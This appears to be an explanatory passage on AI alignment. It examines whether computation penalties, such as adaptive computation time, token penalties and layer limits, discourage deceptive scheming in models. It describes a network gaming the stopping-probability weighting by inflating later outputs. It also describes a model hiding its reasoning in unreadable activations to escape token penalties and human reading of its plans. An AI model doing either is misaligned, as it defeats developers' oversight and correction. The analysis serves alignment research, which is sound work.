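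The post assumes that gradient descent can't adjust the number of passes directly. A commenter pointed to adaptive computation time, which makes this possible. After each pass, the network outputs a probability of stopping, and its final output is an average of every pass's output, weighted by those probabilities. Gradient descent can then change the probabilities, and the training loss can include a penalty for additional passes.

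Another commenter worried that the network could get around the weighting by making its later outputs larger. For example, it could assign a probability of 0.9 to stopping after the first pass and 0.1 to stopping after the tenth, then multiply the tenth pass's output by ten. That output would have its full effect, but the average stopping time would be only 1.9 passes, so a penalty on the average would miss most of the computation. Sharing weights between passes may make this harder, although a network could count its passes and adjust its outputs accordingly. Penalizing the number of passes the network actually runs would avoid the problem, but that number changes in jumps, so it is harder to train on.

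Developers can discourage long written reasoning by lowering the reward slightly for each token the model writes. Hubinger thinks a preference for short chains of thought could make deception unnecessary on easy inputs, where a direct answer takes less work. On difficult inputs, the model has to reason at length anyway, and deception may still be the easiest way to get a good answer. The same model might then be deceptive on some inputs but not others.

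A token penalty also doesn't penalize reasoning that fits inside a single forward pass. A model with 60 layers could perform Carlsmith's ten steps while producing one token, if it had layers to spare. A strong penalty might even encourage this, because the model would save tokens by moving its reasoning from the text into its activations, where developers can't read it. Carlsmith mentions that forcing models to plan in a form people can read is another way to make scheming harder, and a token penalty could undermine that.

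Any direct penalty on computation can also make answers worse, because longer reasoning often improves them. Hubinger expects developers to move away from favouring speed for this reason, since larger models do better partly because they can use simple algorithms that need more computation. Developers still have some reason to limit computation, because with a fixed computing budget, doubling the passes per episode halves the number of episodes they can train on. That discourages wasteful reasoning in general, but the gain from removing a few steps of deception may be too small for developers to notice.

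The effect of each penalty on a model's deliberation depends on where the deliberation takes place:

| Penalty | Separate layers in one pass | Repeated passes through a loop | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Indirect charge, because more steps usually need more stored circuitry | No charge for repeating the same steps | No charge for writing more tokens |
| Number of layers | Hard limit on serial steps | Limits the steps in each pass, but not the number of passes | Limits the steps per token, but not the number of tokens |
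| Loop passes actually run | No charge | Direct charge | Charge only if it adds up the passes for all tokens |
| Tokens written | No charge | No charge for passes between tokens | Direct charge |
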